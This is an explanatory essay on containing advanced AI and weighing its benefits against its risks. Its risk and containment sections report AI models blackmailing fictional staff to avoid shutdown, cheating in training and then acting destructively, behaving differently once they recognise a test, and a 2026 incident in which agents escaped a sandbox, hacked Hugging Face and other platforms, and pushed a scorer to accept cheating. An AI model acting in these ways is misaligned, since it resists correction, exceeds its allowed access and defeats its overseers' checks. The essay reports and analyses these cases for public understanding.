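# Containing advanced AI and weighing its benefits against its risks

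## What is being weighed, and what containment means

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that does work that used to require a human mind, such as writing, programming, answering questions and, increasingly, carrying out whole projects. A few companies build the most capable systems. Many of their leaders expect large gains in medicine, science and income. Some of those leaders, and many researchers, think the systems could also do catastrophic damage, and could even kill or permanently disempower humanity. People disagree about whether the gains from fast progress justify the danger. They also disagree about what, if anything, would achieve containment, which means keeping such a powerful technology under human control once it exists.

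### The basic terms

A *frontier model* is one of the most capable AI models at a given time, and the companies that build such models are called frontier developers. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) extends the term to systems built on these models, including *agents*, which plan and carry out multi-step tasks and use tools with little human intervention. An agent can send a message or run a program itself, whereas a chatbot's bad advice takes effect only if a person acts on it.

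By mid-2026, advanced AI was a large and fast-growing business. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) reports that revenue from frontier models grew by over 400% in a year. It also reports that new models abruptly increased the number of security flaws found in some critical software by more than 1,000%, which helps whoever reaches the flaws first, defender or attacker. *Open-weight models* trailed the frontier by only an estimated 3 to 12 months, depending on the ability. Anyone can download, run and modify these models' trained parameters, which cannot be recalled once they are public.

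*Superintelligence* means AI that exceeds the best humans at practically all intellectual tasks. *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* (Suleyman, 2025) distinguishes it from artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would only match people across all tasks. Today's models beat experts at some tasks, but none is superintelligent.

One route there is *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI does the research that produces more capable AI, which then does that research better. In Wiblin's 2023 interview *Mustafa Suleyman getting Washington and Silicon Valley to tame AI*, Suleyman described a strong form, in which a model updates its own code, retrains itself and produces new parameters. In weaker forms, people stay in charge and hand over part of the work. Something similar is already happening in safety work. Bengio and colleagues report that developers increasingly use AI to oversee other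 AI. Human staff may then struggle to verify the AI doing the overseeing.

*Alignment* means making an AI system's goals and behaviour match what its developers and users intend. Some definitions also include human values, as in *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (Huamani, 2026), an Associated Press survey of executives' views. The difference can matter a lot, because a system could serve its owner's intentions faithfully and harm everyone else.

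*Loss of control* is harder to define. In its plainest sense, it means that AI systems act against human interests and people cannot correct or stop them. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which over 100 experts helped to produce, requires only that AI systems operate outside anyone's control and that regaining control be extremely costly or impossible. The systems need not act harmfully to meet this definition. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) adopts the same wording and adds that even a permanent loss would not always end in extinction.

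*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) criticizes this literature on two points. Writers often don't define the control that people are supposed to lose, and they tend to picture an AI taking over, although enough disruption could make people lose control without any machine gaining it. The second point affects estimates of danger, because a forecaster who considers only takeovers will leave out some disasters.

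### The people and their stakes

The same names recur throughout the debate, and most of them belong to people who make money from AI.

| Person | Role | Commercial stake |
|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei | Chief executive of Anthropic, which former OpenAI staff founded in 2021 | Runs a frontier developer |
| Sam Altman | Chief executive of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT | Runs a frontier developer |
| Demis Hassabis | Co-founder and chairman of Google DeepMind | Helps lead a frontier developer |
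| Elon Musk | Founder of the AI company xAI; also heads Tesla and SpaceX | Founded a frontier developer |
| Mark Zuckerberg | Chief executive of Meta, the owner of Facebook | Runs a company that builds its own models |
| Jensen Huang | Chief executive of Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips | Sells chips to the developers |
| Satya Nadella | Chairman and chief executive of Microsoft | Sells AI products and computing power |
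| Mustafa Suleyman | Chief executive of Microsoft AI; founded DeepMind with Hassabis and others | Builds models for Microsoft |
| Yann LeCun | Pioneer of modern AI and formerly Meta's chief AI scientist | Has founded an AI company |
| Yoshua Bengio | Pioneer of modern AI at the Université de Montréal; chairs the International AI Safety Report | None comparable; founded the nonprofit LawZero |
| Nick Bostrom | Philosopher, author of *Superintelligence* (2014) | None comparable |
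| Eliezer Yudkowsky | Co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit | None comparable |
| Nate Soares | President of that institute; wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) with Yudkowsky | None comparable |

The last four also have interests, though smaller ones, in selling books or in nonprofits whose donors take the danger seriously. But a commercial stake doesn't reliably predict what someone will say. Huamani reports that in September 2026 Amodei, Altman, Musk and Hassabis supported a coordinated slowdown while Zuckerberg and Huang rejected one, though all six stand to gain from AI.

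It can also be unclear whether a company would gain or lose from a rule, because a rule that slows a leading company may hold back its challengers more. Suleyman admitted to a similar difficulty in 2023, when he was running the start-up Inflection AI and arguing for limits on releasing future models openly. He had raised a great deal of money to build his own models, and he told Wiblin that his position was "a bit of a total conflict of interest". He still believed he was right. Although the conflict doesn't make him wrong, it is a reason to look for the same argument from people without one.

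### Containment in *The Coming Wave*

Suleyman set out his idea of containment in *The Coming Wave* (2023), written with Michael Bhaskar, which covers both AI and synthetic biology (the engineering of living things). Rowe (2025) reprints the central definition in *From the Page*: the "overarching ability to control, limit, and, if need be, close down technologies", whether they are still under development or already in use. Containment includes monitoring, since people have to be able to observe a technology in order to limit it. The ability has to hold regardless of the technology's own tendencies or what its users want. Suleyman mostly means fairly ordinary powers, such as stopping a particular use, redirecting a line of research or denying access to people who would do harm.

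The term "containment" comes from the Cold War, when the American diplomat George Kennan proposed using military, economic and cultural pressure to keep the Soviet Union within its borders. In *Containment for AI*, Suleyman (2024) calls for a similarly broad programme, but he wants a balance of power between humans and their tools rather than between rival states. He reserves complete isolation for a few things, such as rogue AI malware or an engineered pathogen.

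What he calls the *containment problem* has two parts. The first is that technologies spread. In the 1440s Gutenberg's printing press in Mainz was the only one in Europe, and fifty years later there were around 1,000. Demand lowers costs, which increases demand further. The second is that technologies have effects nobody predicts. Edison meant the phonograph for recording people's thoughts and helping the blind, and refrigerator makers did not intend to damage the ozone layer. Each part makes the other worse, because the more people have a tool and adapt it, the less its inventor can foresee.

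Suleyman expects AI to be harder to contain than most technologies. It is useful for almost anything, it improves very quickly, it lets a small group have an outsized effect, and it can act partly on its own. Governments want it for power, companies want it for profit, and researchers tend to publish openly. In the Marketplace interview *It's imperative and nearly impossible to contain artificial intelligence, expert says* (2023), he said that only 20 organisations could then train really powerful models, and that falling costs would probably let 200 million people do so within a decade.

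The book's first chapter is titled "Containment Is Not Possible" and a late one "Containment Must Be Possible". The titles are less contradictory than they look. The first is a judgement about the world as it stands, in which no one has ever stopped a whole wave of general-purpose technology. The second rests on what Suleyman expects without containment, which is either catastrophe through uncontrolled spread or a surveillance state that frightened governments build to prevent one. He thinks giving up new technology would also be disastrous, because populations are ageing and resources are scarce.

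But containment could be necessary without being achievable. Suleyman more or less grants this. He told Heuer (2024), in *AI and society*, that containment "looks almost impossible in many respects" and yet must be possible "for all our sakes". The need for containment is a reason to try it, but evidence that it could work has to come from precedents.

The precedents are mixed. Nuclear weapons have spread to few countries because of deliberate policy and the cost and difficulty of making them, but thousands of warheads remain and there have been many accidents. Suleyman calls them "a very partial and uneasy exception". The 1987 Montreal Protocol phased out ozone-destroying chemicals, but these were a narrow class of substances. Suleyman's most encouraging case is aircraft, which he cites in Axios' *AI pioneer Mustafa Suleyman* as a technology that strict licensing has successfully contained.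 Yet his 2024 essay includes planes among the inventions that inevitably become cheap and spread everywhere. Both statements can be true only if containment usually means governing a technology that has already spread, which has a much better historical record. However, aviation became safe partly by learning from crashes, and regulators could not learn in the same way from an irreversible failure.

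### The ten steps

*The Coming Wave* ends with ten steps toward containment, arranged as concentric circles that widen from the laboratory to the whole of society. Suleyman thinks none of the steps is sufficient alone.

1. Technical safety: a research effort on the scale of the Apollo programme, including work on an off switch that cannot fail.
2. Audits: outside checks on how systems behave, and checks on who is buying access to them.
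3. Choke points: using the few places where supply is concentrated, such as advanced chips and large-scale cloud computing, to slow development and buy time.
4. Makers: bringing critics into the work, so that the people who build the technology include those who worry about it.
5. Businesses: new kinds of company that reconcile profit with a social purpose.
6. Governments: more technical expertise in the state, licences for the developers of the most sophisticated systems, and a shift of taxation from labour towards capital.
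7. Alliances: treaties, including treaties with adversaries, and an international AI Audit Authority.
8. Culture: a habit among developers of admitting failures quickly so that others can learn from them.
9. Movements: public pressure on everyone above, with citizens' assemblies as one channel.
10. Coherence: making the other nine reinforce one another.

Reviewers found this the weakest part of the book. The one for Air University called most of the steps "grandiose and largely unattainable", blaming bureaucracy and cost, and the review in Issues in Science and Technology singles out the policy proposals as the book's most problematic aspect. This criticism is unfair to some of the steps. The United States used a choke point in October 2022, when it restricted exports of advanced chips to China, and Anthropic and OpenAI have since committed to letting independent evaluators work inside their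 companies. The criticism is fairer for steps that require rival states or a worldwide public to act together. Because Suleyman holds that no single layer is enough, he cannot rely on the easier steps alone.

### How containment differs from alignment

In Suleyman's shorthand, containing a system means securing and controlling it, and aligning it means making it "care" enough about humans not to harm them. *A warning about 'model welfare'* (Suleyman, 2026) recounts a 2026 incident in which both failed. A large group of AI agents was told to get the highest score they could on a test of ability, and each agent was supposed to stay inside a sealed computing environment. They broke out onto the live internet and hacked into other systems for information that would help with the test. Alignment failed because the agents pursued the score by means that nobody intended; better-aligned agents would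 have stayed inside even if they were able to leave. Containment also failed, since a secure environment would have held the agents whatever they tried.

Alignment and containment can each make up for a lack of the other, up to a point. But aligning a model with its user's wishes doesn't protect against a user who wants to do harm. Suleyman therefore distinguished in 2023 between misuse, where people direct a model to do harm, and autonomy, where the model itself runs out of control. Containment has to deal with both, and it may fail if the model becomes more capable than the people guarding it. *The Coming Wave* leaves open how to build an off switch for technologies that might actively resist.

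People disagree about whether containment or alignment should take priority. LatestLY's *Microsoft AI CEO Mustafa Suleyman warns industry against rushing AI development*, from January 2026, reports that Suleyman urged companies to put containment before full alignment. He has also proposed building systems with narrower abilities. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* points out that the computer scientist Stuart Russell treats alignment as the central challenge in his 2019 book, which has "the problem of control" in its subtitle.

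### Five questions that divide the positions

Participants in the debate fall roughly into three camps. Optimists expect AI to transform the world and think its risks can be managed without a slowdown. The cautious think those risks require restraint, and the dismissive think the dangers are unreal, remote or exaggerated. People reach these positions for different reasons, depending on how they answer five questions.

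When deciding how fast to develop advanced AI, the total benefit matters less than the part people would lose by going more carefully. A cure that arrives five years late is a real loss to those who die in the meantime, but a much smaller one to everybody after them.

Many participants in the debate give a personal catastrophe probability, or p(doom) in the field's slang, which is their estimate of the chance that advanced AI kills or permanently disempowers humanity. These estimates differ very widely.

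Two people can agree on the benefits of advanced AI and the probability of harm and still disagree about how much risk is acceptable. The answer depends on ethical questions, such as whether people not yet born count and whether a few companies may take that risk on behalf of everyone else.

Delay helps only if somebody uses the time to make AI safer or to prepare for its failures. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which governments that act too early may entrench ineffective measures, while those that wait for conclusive data may leave society exposed.

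If one developer holds back while others continue, it may just give up its place to a less careful rival, or it may make holding back easier for the rest. Someone who is sure of the first outcome can think the danger is grave and still see no point in slowing down.

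## The benefits claimed for fast progress

Among the heads of AI companies, Amodei has given the fullest account of what people stand to gain. His essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) describes what would follow if companies built what he calls powerful AI, a model smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields. It could work alone on a task for days or weeks and run experiments by directing people or laboratory robots. The computers that trained it could run millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed, working on separate problems or together. Amodei calls this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter".

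Amodei does not expect powerful AI to transform the world in days. Extra intelligence is worth less once something else is in short supply, just as more pilots add little to an air force that has run out of planes. Experiments take time because cells and animals grow at their own pace. The data may not exist, as in particle physics, where clever theorists are waiting for a bigger accelerator. Some systems are too chaotic for anyone to predict far ahead. Laws and habits slow change, and physics sets absolute limits. Amodei thinks these constraints will severely limit powerful AI at first, but that it will then find ways around many of them, for instance by inventing laboratory methods that replace animal experiments.

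### Decades of medicine in five to ten years

Amodei applies this reasoning to biology in his best-known estimate. He believes that about one major discovery a year drives more than half of the field's progress. Most of these discoveries are tools, such as genome sequencing or the gene-editing technique CRISPR. He thinks a shortage of talent limits them more than a lack of money or laboratory time, because the same few researchers make them repeatedly, often on small budgets and years later than they could have. Biologists had known of CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realize they could use it for general gene editing. Many such discoveries don't depend on one another, so millions of AIs could pursue them at the same time.

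From this he guesses that powerful AI could make the discoveries at least ten times as fast, which would fit 50 to 100 years of progress into 5 to 10 years. He doubts that 100 years of progress could fit into one year, because some experiments have to follow others and each takes time.

The estimate depends on the factor of ten. Amodei's evidence for that factor comes from past successes, but missed opportunities are much easier to see afterwards. The history of CRISPR suggests that better researchers would have made the discovery sooner, but it doesn't show how many similar discoveries remain. Tools also need work before they help patients. Amodei mentions that CRISPR needed years of improvement in accuracy for safe use in humans.

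If the estimate is right, Amodei expects that nearly all natural infectious diseases would be preventable or treatable, cancer cases and deaths would fall by 95% or more, Alzheimer's would be preventable, most mental illness would be curable, and people would perhaps live to 150. He is less confident about poverty, because economies depend more on human institutions. He guesses that about half of the health benefits could reach even the poorest countries within 5 to 10 years. He sees no strong reason to think AI will inherently favour peace or democracy.

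Amodei repeated the medical claim in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), writing that AI could cure most major diseases in the next 5 to 10 years (between 2031 and 2036). His 2024 essay gave the same dates for these cures if powerful AI arrived early. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, so he has a personal reason to want speed. Yet he argues in the 2026 essay for slowing down, because he thinks an extra year or two of safety work could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

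### Abundance and personal empowerment

Other leaders make equally large claims with less supporting reasoning. In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* (July 2026), Hassabis predicts "perhaps 10x of the Industrial Revolution at 10x the speed". He expects faster drug discovery, new sources of clean energy and new materials, and thinks resources might eventually stop limiting human progress. He gives no calculation for either figure, so they are best read as a statement of how important he thinks AI is.

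Altman and Pachocki (2026), in *Built for broad benefit*, compare AI to electricity, which reached rural American homes in the 1920s and made later progress in medicine and industry possible. They say OpenAI aims to speed up science and economic growth, and to give everyone on Earth "a personal AGI". The comparison is better evidence for large benefits than for fast ones, because the gains they cite, including about 23 more years of average lifespan, took most of a century and also needed sanitation and better healthcare. Altman has made a bolder, though tentative, claim elsewhere. PYMNTS, in *Sam Altman Aims to Make AI the New Internet*, quotes him as writing that "maybe with 10 gigawatts of compute, AI can figure out how to cure cancer". The gigawatt figure measures computing power by the electricity it draws.

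Zuckerberg emphasises the benefits to individuals. In Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, from August 2026, he describes a personal agent for everyone, a patient tutor in every subject, and tools that let people invent things or start businesses without large teams. He expects employment to increase over time. He and his wife, Priscilla Chan, once aimed to help scientists cure or prevent all diseases this century, and he now thinks this will be possible much sooner.

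A slowdown would affect some of these promised benefits more than others. A cure for Alzheimer's may require AI well beyond today's, while tutoring and help with paperwork mostly require a good existing model at a low price. Slower progress at the frontier would therefore have little effect on tutoring or paperwork help, provided that companies kept making current models cheaper and easier to use.

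### The cost of delay

About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, uses the daily figure to argue that going without superintelligence is not a safe default. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease, who might die in surgery but will die without it. If advanced AI would have saved the people who are now dying, each year of delay could lead to as many as 62 million preventable deaths.

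The argument corrects an omission, since counting only the deaths AI might cause leaves out those it might prevent. But the full figure depends on several premises.

AI would have to prevent nearly all of the deaths, including those from old age. In calculating life expectancy, Bostrom assumes that superintelligence would bring rejuvenation medicine, which would restore old people to youthful health. Cures for particular diseases would achieve less, since an old person who survives cancer often dies of something else soon after.

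The treatments would also have to reach people, but a slow rollout weakens the argument less than one might expect. Suppose that new treatments eventually prevent half of all deaths but take twenty years to spread. Inventing them a year later would delay the whole rollout by a year and lead to about 31 million more deaths, half the number in one year, however long the rollout takes. Delay makes no difference to people the treatments never reach, and Amodei points out that many existing health measures have still not reached everyone.

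The weakest premise is that delaying AI by a year delays cures by a year. This holds if medical progress is limited by a shortage of better ideas. If it is limited by laboratory capacity, trial enrollment or regulatory review, faster AI will mostly add to the backlog of treatments waiting to be tested or approved, and somewhat slower AI may not delay any patient's treatment. Researchers could also keep using existing models during a slowdown in frontier development.

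Lastly, the AI must not kill the people it was supposed to save. Bostrom includes that risk in his models and still often favours moving quickly, but the models use a *person-affecting view*, which counts only people who exist now. In a discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* on the forum LessWrong, he wrote that he would not argue that this view is correct. In 2003 he had counted future people too, and estimated that each second's delay in settling space loses the potential for over ten trillion human lives. That reasoning can still favour very long delays if they make extinction less likely, because extinction would prevent all future human lives.

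### Results so far

The optimists' best evidence comes from mathematics. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. He had found the proof with Claude, the company's AI, and released it in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). A month earlier, OpenAI had posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions to or progress on 372 problems. AI can now prove unsolved theorems, which is part of Amodei's definition of powerful AI.

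The economic evidence is much weaker. *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (Furman, 2026) uses the Federal Reserve's model of the US economy to estimate what would have happened without the boom in data centres. Furman, a Harvard economist and former chair of the White House Council of Economic Advisers, found that building them had raised GDP by only about 0.3% by the third quarter of 2026. Spending had risen above its earlier trend by 1.3% of GDP, but about a percentage point of that went on imported equipment, which adds nothing to American output. Rising share prices also encouraged people to spend, and the two effects together raised GDP by about 0.6%.

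*Without data centers, GDP growth was 0.1% in the first half* (Lichtenberg, 2025) reported an earlier calculation by Furman that US growth in early 2025 would have been almost zero without data centres and information technology. That calculation simply subtracted the spending on them. The newer figure differs because it also allows for imports and for the higher interest rates that discourage other investment when demand rises.

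However, the 0.3% does not measure the benefits Amodei and Hassabis promise. Data centres are part of the cost of AI, and the benefits come from what people do with them. Furman left those benefits out of the simulation. He believes AI has begun to raise productivity (output per hour of work), but calls the signs "debatable and not large".

Economists at the Federal Reserve reached a similar view. Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, found that most firms use AI lightly or not at all, and that the recent rise in productivity growth probably has older causes. Ma (2026), in *One of Stanford’s original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun*, reports the opposite opinion, based on a doubling of productivity growth in 2025. But output per hour can rise simply because firms work their existing staff and equipment harder. CSIS's *America’s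 Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* cites a San Francisco Fed measure that removes this effect and allows for investment in equipment. On that measure, productivity grew by 0.07% in the year to early 2026, while output per hour grew by about 2.5%.

None of this rules out large gains later. The productivity figures stop before the summer of 2026, when Amodei says progress became drastically faster. Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026), in *The AI Buildout and the Economy*, write that a technology of this kind usually improves and gets cheaper before firms adopt it, and that national productivity rises only after that. Early sceptics can be badly wrong about that last step. Smith (2026), in *What the AI boom is doing for Americans*, recalls that the economist Paul Krugman predicted in 1998 that the internet would matter no more to the economy than the fax machine.

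Furman expects a moderate gain. 冯 (2026), in *AI真的提高了生产力了吗？* ("Has AI really raised productivity?"), quotes his forecast that US productivity growth will rise from 1.5% a year to about 2.5%. That would be very good by ordinary standards, but well short of the 10% that some in Silicon Valley hope for. Over ten years, growth of 1.5% makes an hour's work 16% more productive, 2.5% makes it 28% more productive, and 10% makes it more than twice as productive.

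Furman also says that perhaps a tenth of firms have worked out how to get large gains from AI, and that firms could still gain a great deal from existing models even if the models stopped improving. If so, much of the economic benefit over the next few years depends on adoption, and slower progress in frontier models would put less of it at risk than the headline promises suggest.

### Why medicine is slower than mathematics

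A mathematician can publish a proof as soon as a person or computer has checked it. Failed attempts also have few consequences. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *New Math from OpenAI* that OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 problems. The model made no reported progress on roughly nine in ten, but those failures used computing time and harmed nobody.

Drug developers can't yet reliably calculate what a new molecule will do in a human body, so they have to test it in people. AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* describes how this testing works in the United States, using figures from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA).

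| Stage | People | Question | Duration | Share that move on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phase 1 | 20 to 100 | Is it safe, and at what dose? | Several months | About 70% |
| Phase 2 | Up to several hundred | Does it seem to work? | Several months to 2 years | About 33% |
| Phase 3 | 300 to 3,000 | Is it better than the alternative? | 1 to 4 years | 25% to 30% |

Multiplied together, these rates mean that only about 6% or 7% of drugs that enter trials get through all three phases. AI could supply more candidates, which would put extra pressure on the trial system, or better ones, which would raise the success rate and might need smaller trials.

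There are still few measured results. As of October 2026, the FDA had not fully approved any drug that AI discovered or designed. At least two had failed, one in Phase 1 and one in Phase 2. The closest to approval is zasocitinib, a psoriasis treatment, on which the FDA should decide in early 2027. Whether it counts as an AI-discovered drug is disputed, because its discoverer, Nimbus, combined machine learning with physics-based simulation. This record is weak evidence about the newest models, because a drug designed with a 2026 model would still be years from approval even if it worked perfectly.

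Amodei argues that drug trials are slow largely because most new drugs barely work, so researchers need huge studies to detect a small effect. Regulators approved the mRNA vaccines against COVID-19 in nine months, and he expects that very effective drugs could be approved in about a year. But in a pandemic, people fall ill quickly enough to show whether a vaccine works. To show that a drug prevents Alzheimer's, researchers must wait for the disease to appear in people who did not take it, however good the drug is. Amodei accepts that ageing poses a similar problem, and he thinks researchers will need reliable early signs that a treatment for it is working.

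Drug approval looks like a larger obstacle in Amodei's more recent writing. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), he says that a drug typically takes 7 to 8 years to pass through the American or European approval system, and that AI will overload that system unless governments reform it. If approval still took that long, a drug that entered the system in 2029 would reach patients in 2036 or 2037, when the period in which he forecasts cures for most major diseases will be ending or over. His forecast therefore depends on faster approval as well as better AI.

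He proposes that regulators decide now what evidence would persuade them to accept AI predictions of toxicity in place of some animal tests. They could also let researchers compare treated patients with existing records, so that trials need fewer participants. A wrong prediction would expose patients to a harmful drug, and regulators will need results from real patients to learn which predictions they can trust. But several of these reforms would also speed up drugs already in development, with or without more capable AI.

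## The dangers, and how likely they are thought to be

Amodei also sees dangers in the technology he has hopes for. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), he asks what a national security adviser should worry about if the "country of geniuses", with a population of 50 million, appeared somewhere in about 2027. Its inhabitants might have hostile aims of their own. They might work for anyone who hired them, including terrorists. A dictator or a company might control them all. Even if the country were peaceful, it might put most people out of work, or produce so many inventions so quickly that societies could not adjust.

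### The main routes to catastrophe

AI could take control from people only if it were both able and disposed to do so. Amodei thinks powerful AI would be able to. Even without a body, it could take over robots and vehicles, or pay people to act for it. Its disposition is harder to judge, and he relies mostly on experiments. When researchers told Claude they were going to shut it down, it sometimes blackmailed the fictional employees who controlled the off switch. Other companies' models often did the same. In another experiment, researchers told Claude not to cheat but trained it in environments where cheating was possible. It cheated, and then started behaving destructively in other ways, as if it had concluded that it was a bad person. Anthropic solved this by telling the model it was welcome to cheat.

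Critics say such experiments entrap the model, because the researchers set up a situation in which bad behaviour is the obvious next step. Amodei answers that ordinary training may contain similar traps that nobody has noticed, and that the cheating experiment used Anthropic's real training environments. He does not think tests before release can reliably find the problem. Claude Sonnet 4.5 could recognise that it was being tested, and when researchers altered a model's internal workings so that it no longer registered a test, it behaved worse. He also does not expect rival AI systems to keep one another in check, because companies train their systems in similar ways, so the systems may fail together.

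People could also use an obedient AI to cause mass destruction. Amodei worries most about biological weapons. Few people can make one, and those who can usually have a doctorate, a career and a lot to lose. A capable model could give the same ability to someone with a grievance and no training. In mid-2025, Anthropic's measurements suggested that models might already be doubling or tripling the likelihood of success in several relevant areas, and models have improved a great deal since. Anthropic and some other companies run filters that block help with biological weapons, but no law requires them to.

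Amodei thinks the best objection is that very few people would try, because the work takes months and the weapon might well infect its maker. He would bet against an attack happening as soon as many people are able to carry one out. But even a tiny risk per person matters if enough people have the ability. Suppose 100 million people could carry out an attack, and each had a one-in-a-billion chance of doing so in a given year. The chance of at least one attack would be about 10% a year and 63% over a decade. Nobody knows the real figures, but the example shows why Amodei won't rely on few people wanting to attack.

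An attack of this sort could kill millions, though killing everyone would be much harder. His most extreme example is *mirror life*, organisms built from mirror-image versions of ordinary biological molecules, which existing life might be unable to break down. Scientists warned in 2024 that someone could plausibly create mirror bacteria within one to a few decades, and a sufficiently powerful AI might shorten that time. He ranks cyberattacks lower. AI-led attacks have already happened, some for state espionage, but they are less likely to kill people, and defenders have a better chance of keeping up.

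A government or company could use AI to seize power. Dictators today need soldiers, police and officials, who sometimes refuse orders. Armed drones would not refuse, and AI could read a whole population's communications to find dissent before it spread. Amodei worries most about the Chinese Communist Party, then about democratic governments that turn these tools on their own citizens. He also includes AI companies, which he admits is awkward as the head of one. Whoever leads in AI could use it to build better AI and become impossible to catch. Amodei acknowledges that preventing this conflicts with keeping AI under control, because taking time to build AI carefully could let an authoritarian state get ahead.

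Economic disruption is the least deadly of these routes. In 2025, Amodei predicted that AI could displace half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years. When machines took over farm work, people moved to factories and later to offices. Amodei doubts that workers will be able to make a similar move this time, since AI is improving at most kinds of mental work at once and would probably be good at the new jobs too. Some economists would reply that people can still earn a living by specialising in whatever they are least bad at. Amodei thinks this argument fails if AI is thousands of times more productive than people, because dealing with people could then be more trouble than their work is worth.

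Unemployment could have lasting political effects. Governments depend on their citizens' work, which gives citizens some power over them. If machines owned by a few people produced nearly everything, ordinary people could lose that power for good. That would count as a catastrophe under definitions that include permanent disempowerment and not only extinction.

### The argument that superintelligence would kill everyone

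Yudkowsky and Soares focus on loss of control and reach a much more pessimistic conclusion than Amodei. Their central claim, according to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025), is that people will by default lose control of superhuman AI if they build it. In the wording Lawfare quotes, the claim is limited to a superintelligence built with "anything remotely like current techniques" and something like today's understanding of AI. On this view, a safe superintelligence might be possible some day, but nobody now knows how to make one.

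The argument begins with how companies make AI systems that Yudkowsky and Soares describe as "grown, not crafted". Engineers arrange billions of numbers into a repetitive mathematical structure, and an automatic process then adjusts the numbers to improve the outputs. Nobody writes the system's goals into it or can yet reliably read them from the numbers. Amodei agrees on this point, and also calls training closer to growing something than to building it.

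Yudkowsky and Soares argue that training does not determine what goals a system will pursue. Training rewards good behaviour, but systems with different goals can behave the same way while they have few options, and their behaviour may differ only when they have more. They compare this with evolution. Our ancestors developed a taste for sweetness because sugar gave them energy, and people later used their intelligence to invent sweeteners with no calories. An observer who knew only that evolution had favoured getting energy would not have predicted this. A superintelligence might likewise prefer strange substitutes for whatever its developers had rewarded.

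A superintelligence with such goals could be deadly without hating anyone. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources and without interference, and people use resources and might switch the system off or build a rival. Yudkowsky and Soares think a system far better than humans at planning and invention would win any conflict, even if nobody could say in advance how. In *The Problem*, the research leaders of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) put the probability of extinction at "upward of 90%" unless governments respond aggressively and soon, which is why they want a ban.

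Amodei thinks this treats a vague argument about incentives as proof. In his view, it assumes that a model has "a single, coherent, narrow goal" and chooses whatever means will best achieve it. Anthropic's researchers have instead found that models pick up a wide range of humanlike motives and personas from the writing they learn from, and that later training seems mostly to select among these personas.

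Yudkowsky denies that the number of goals matters and says he describes a single goal only because that is easier to explain. A superintelligence might value paperclips, staples and a hundred other things, and get less from each extra unit of something the more it already has. It would soon have enough of most of them and would then put nearly all its remaining resources into the one whose value levels off most slowly, so it would act very much like a system with a single goal. His defenders therefore say that single-mindedness is a conclusion of the argument, and that Amodei has mistaken it for an assumption.

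This answers only part of Amodei's objection. The reasoning about paperclips and staples applies to a system that compares all the possible outcomes and picks the best, but it doesn't show that training will produce such a system. Some who side with Yudkowsky expect a model's quirks to fade as its abilities grow, because they see the quirks as ways of coping with limited ability. Studying today's models can't settle whether they're right, because those models' abilities are still limited.

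Amodei takes the danger seriously for less theoretical reasons. Training already produces many kinds of odd behaviour. Some of it will be persistent and some will be harmful, and both matter more as models become more capable. A model might imitate the rebellious machines of science fiction, or take a moral idea to the point of killing people. This position is easier to defend than the book's because it doesn't depend on one particular story, but it provides no way to calculate how likely a disaster is.

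Other critics dispute different steps in the argument. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, argue that the book predicts alien drives, but the misbehaviour it cites as evidence looks humanlike. They have a stake in this, since their critics say their own work will destroy the world. Even if they are right, humanlike drives are only partly reassuring, because some humans have tried to conquer the world.

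Understanding AI's *The case for AI doom isn't very convincing* instead questions whether superhuman intelligence would give an AI enough power to kill everyone. Many people in the AI industry accept that it would, and disagree with Yudkowsky only about whether they can give the system good goals. Amodei's list of the limits on intelligence gives the objection some support. If slow experiments and unpredictable systems would hold back an AI trying to cure cancer, they would also hold back one trying to take over. But they might only delay it, and Amodei expects powerful AI to find ways around many of these limits.

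### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

The breakout that Suleyman cites as a failure of both alignment and containment gave both sides a real case to argue about in July 2026. OpenAI was testing the agents involved on cybersecurity tasks. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 of them communicated through an unauthorised channel between July 7 and July 13. *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (Axios, 2026) puts the number of agents in the thousands and the number of messages at more than 70,000. The systems they hacked included Hugging Face, an online hub for AI models and datasets. They kept coordinating after they had found the answers, and spent days trying to get the scoring system to accept their cheating.

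The attack caused limited harm. OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Testing Environment, Breach Hugging Face and Other Platforms* (2026), an entry in an incident database, lists four other platforms that the agents breached, along with disruption and the removal of data. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI did not know about the attack while it was happening. Two independent research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, later investigated at OpenAI's request, but they examined only the week of July 7 to 13, so their findings cover little of what led up to the attack or how OpenAI responded to it.

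Amodei gives the incident as one of his two reasons for wanting a slowdown. He accepts that it injured nobody and did very little economic damage. He is alarmed that the agents behaved like a "fanatically devoted collective", attacking targets nobody had asked them to attack and sacrificing themselves for the group. A more capable but equally misaligned swarm could do catastrophic damage. He worries that within 6 to 12 months (between March and September 2027) such a swarm could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers, possibly at a cost of hundreds of billions of dollars. He does not explain how he arrived at those dates. He adds that milder incidents have happened across the industry, including at Anthropic.

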